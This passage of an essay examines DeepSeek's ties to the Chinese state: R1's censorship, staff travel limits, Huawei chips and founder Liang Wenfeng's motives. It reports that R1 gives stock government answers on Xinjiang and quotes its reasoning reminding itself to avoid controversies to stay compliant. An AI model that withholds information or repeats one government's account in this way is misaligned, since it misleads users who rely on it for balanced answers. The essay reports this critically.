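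Later evidence suggests that some of R1's censorship is in the model itself, though many people at first thought it was only on DeepSeek's website. Mowshowitz wrote in January 2025 that R1 would give "a good, well-balanced answer" on forbidden topics to anyone who hosted it themselves. Xu, who had tested this, was more careful, telling ChinaTalk that most of the filtering happened on the company's servers but that some was in the model. China Media Project later asked an updated R1, through the outside host OpenRouter, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. R1 gave a stock reply about the government's efforts to protect tradition and named no programmes. Willison (2025) reproduced a passage of R1's reasoning, seen by the journalist Jon Keegan, that includes a reminder to "avoid any mention of controversies or allegations to stay compliant". A website filter can't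 put that into a model's reasoning, so it must have come from training.

Some critics think this censorship settles whether DeepSeek acts for the state. In *Seatbelts and straitjackets*, von Csefalvay argues that the system's "state-friendly guardrails" mean the idea that no official meddled "starts to crumble". But China Media Project got much the same stock reply from a model by Zhipu, another Chinese company. Beijing requires such censorship of all chatbots that serve the Chinese public, so DeepSeek's compliance with the law doesn't show that it is closer to the state than its rivals are.

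A free model that repeats one government's account of Xinjiang is still a problem for Teortaxes's hope that open models will distribute power, because it extends that government's power a little wherever people use it. Others can partly remedy this by changing the model they download. According to Xu, within weeks of R1's release, the American search company Perplexity was already hosting it on US servers and promising no censorship. But most users of DeepSeek's own app will never look for such a version.

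Restrictions on DeepSeek's staff tightened after R1. Osawa and Liu reported in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* that executives had forbidden some researchers to travel abroad freely. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* added that staff working on models had to surrender their passports, and that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had decided this. Zhejiang officials were also screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers. By May 2026 the state's role was clearer. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that people doing advanced AI work at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, need official approval to leave the country. Beijing had long restricted travel by academics and managers of state companies,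 but applying such limits so widely in private business was new.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the timing to the Party's habit of encouraging technology companies when it feels technologically weak and reasserting control when it feels strong. DeepSeek did much to make Beijing feel strong. If Carnegie is right, DeepSeek's independence in 2023 and 2024 was partly due to official indifference, which ended because of the company's own success.

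### What the state gains

The Chinese state has benefited from DeepSeek, whatever it has or hasn't done for the company. Government bodies got R1 free for their internal systems. The industry ministry had set a goal of two or three internationally recognised Chinese open-source projects by 2025, and Xu said DeepSeek would be a triumph for everyone there, "whether they had a role in it or not". China's foreign minister had also told the United Nations that China wanted to use open-source AI to help poorer countries, and R1 made that offer more credible.

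Huawei gains too. According to investor minutes reported by ChinaTalk, it allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang said DeepSeek bought them mainly to support a domestic hardware industry. DeepSeek's engineers could be more valuable to Huawei than its orders. Developers stay with Nvidia largely because of CUDA, the software they use to program its chips. Xu pointed out that DeepSeek had learned to program Nvidia's chips at a level below CUDA, and the same skill could help Huawei improve its own software.

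This is the strongest sign in Liang's own account that he pursues a national aim for its own sake. Somebody who cared only about the research would buy whichever chips trained models fastest. But Liang also has a selfish reason, because a good Chinese supplier would protect DeepSeek from the American chip embargo.

Liang mentioned "noncompliant chips" to investors. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* reports that DeepSeek insisted in early 2025 that it had used no illegally imported chips, which may have been true at the time. Evading American rules helps Beijing by keeping a leading Chinese laboratory competitive. But it also works against Beijing's wish to move Chinese AI onto Chinese hardware, and a laboratory that simply carried out state policy would have put Huawei first.

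### "A contributor rather than a free-rider"

Liang has always talked about China, but his emphasis has changed. In 2023 he told Yu that he wanted even small apps to have cheap access to large models, "instead of monopolizing the technology in the hands of a few people and companies". That is very close to Teortaxes's own view, and it doesn't mention countries. A year later Liang told her that China "should gradually become a contributor rather than a free-rider". Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, noticed that between the two interviews Liang had moved from talking about giving something to the world towards proving that Chinese engineers could do original work.

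The 2024 remark is partly patriotic, but Liang was criticising China's own behaviour. He said Chinese companies had for thirty years treated Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) as if it fell from the sky, when generations of people in a largely Western technical community had worked to achieve it. He wanted China to join that community and contribute its share. A nationalist who saw technology as a contest would be unlikely to say that China owed something for its rivals' achievements.

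Xu thinks this mixture is common among Chinese open-source engineers. Open source is "borderless by definition", he told Schneider, and people at its conferences sort themselves by programming language rather than nationality. Chinese engineers are also tired of hearing that anything China makes must be copied or stolen, which is partly why they are so pleased when foreigners use their code. Xu called this "somewhat nationalistic but also engineering pride". He saw a tension between the two feelings but didn't think they were irreconcilable. He also suspected that Liang's rare interviews were partly recruiting pitches, and appealing to national pride is a good way to recruit graduates who could earn more elsewhere.

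By 2026 ChinaTalk thought Liang had "somewhat settled into the national-champion role". In the investor minutes he used phrases like "historic mission" when predicting that China would break the American hold on its chip supply. He expected America to keep its lead in capability for now while China drove down the price of intelligence, as it had done with manufactured goods. Zhang quotes him in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* as saying that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources". "Us" could mean DeepSeek or China, and perhaps by then he saw little need to distinguish them.

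But Liang was speaking to investors, who asked more questions about training on Chinese chips than about anything else. Telling them that history guarantees those chips will improve also protects his company's valuation. ChinaTalk thought Liang saw integration with the domestic industry as inevitable and agreed with Beijing about technological independence, but didn't want to be "an out-and-proud part of China, Inc." He also discouraged any glorification of individual researchers and kept describing his staff as "regular people", which would be odd if he wanted to be a national hero.

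Liang can mean what he says about curiosity and still be very useful to the Chinese state. DeepSeek's usefulness depends on what Beijing wants, not on his motives for building it. Since 2025 Beijing has wanted cheap, famous, open Chinese models, and no one had to instruct Liang to make them.

The harder case is a conflict between the two aims, most likely over the release of weights. Schneider's "base case" in early 2025 was that Beijing would restrict what laboratories could publish once open models became powerful enough to, say, break into a hospital's computers. Xu also saw many ways this could go badly. Liang promised Yu that DeepSeek would not go closed-source, but few officials were paying attention at the time. If Beijing forbade the next release, he could not realistically keep that promise.
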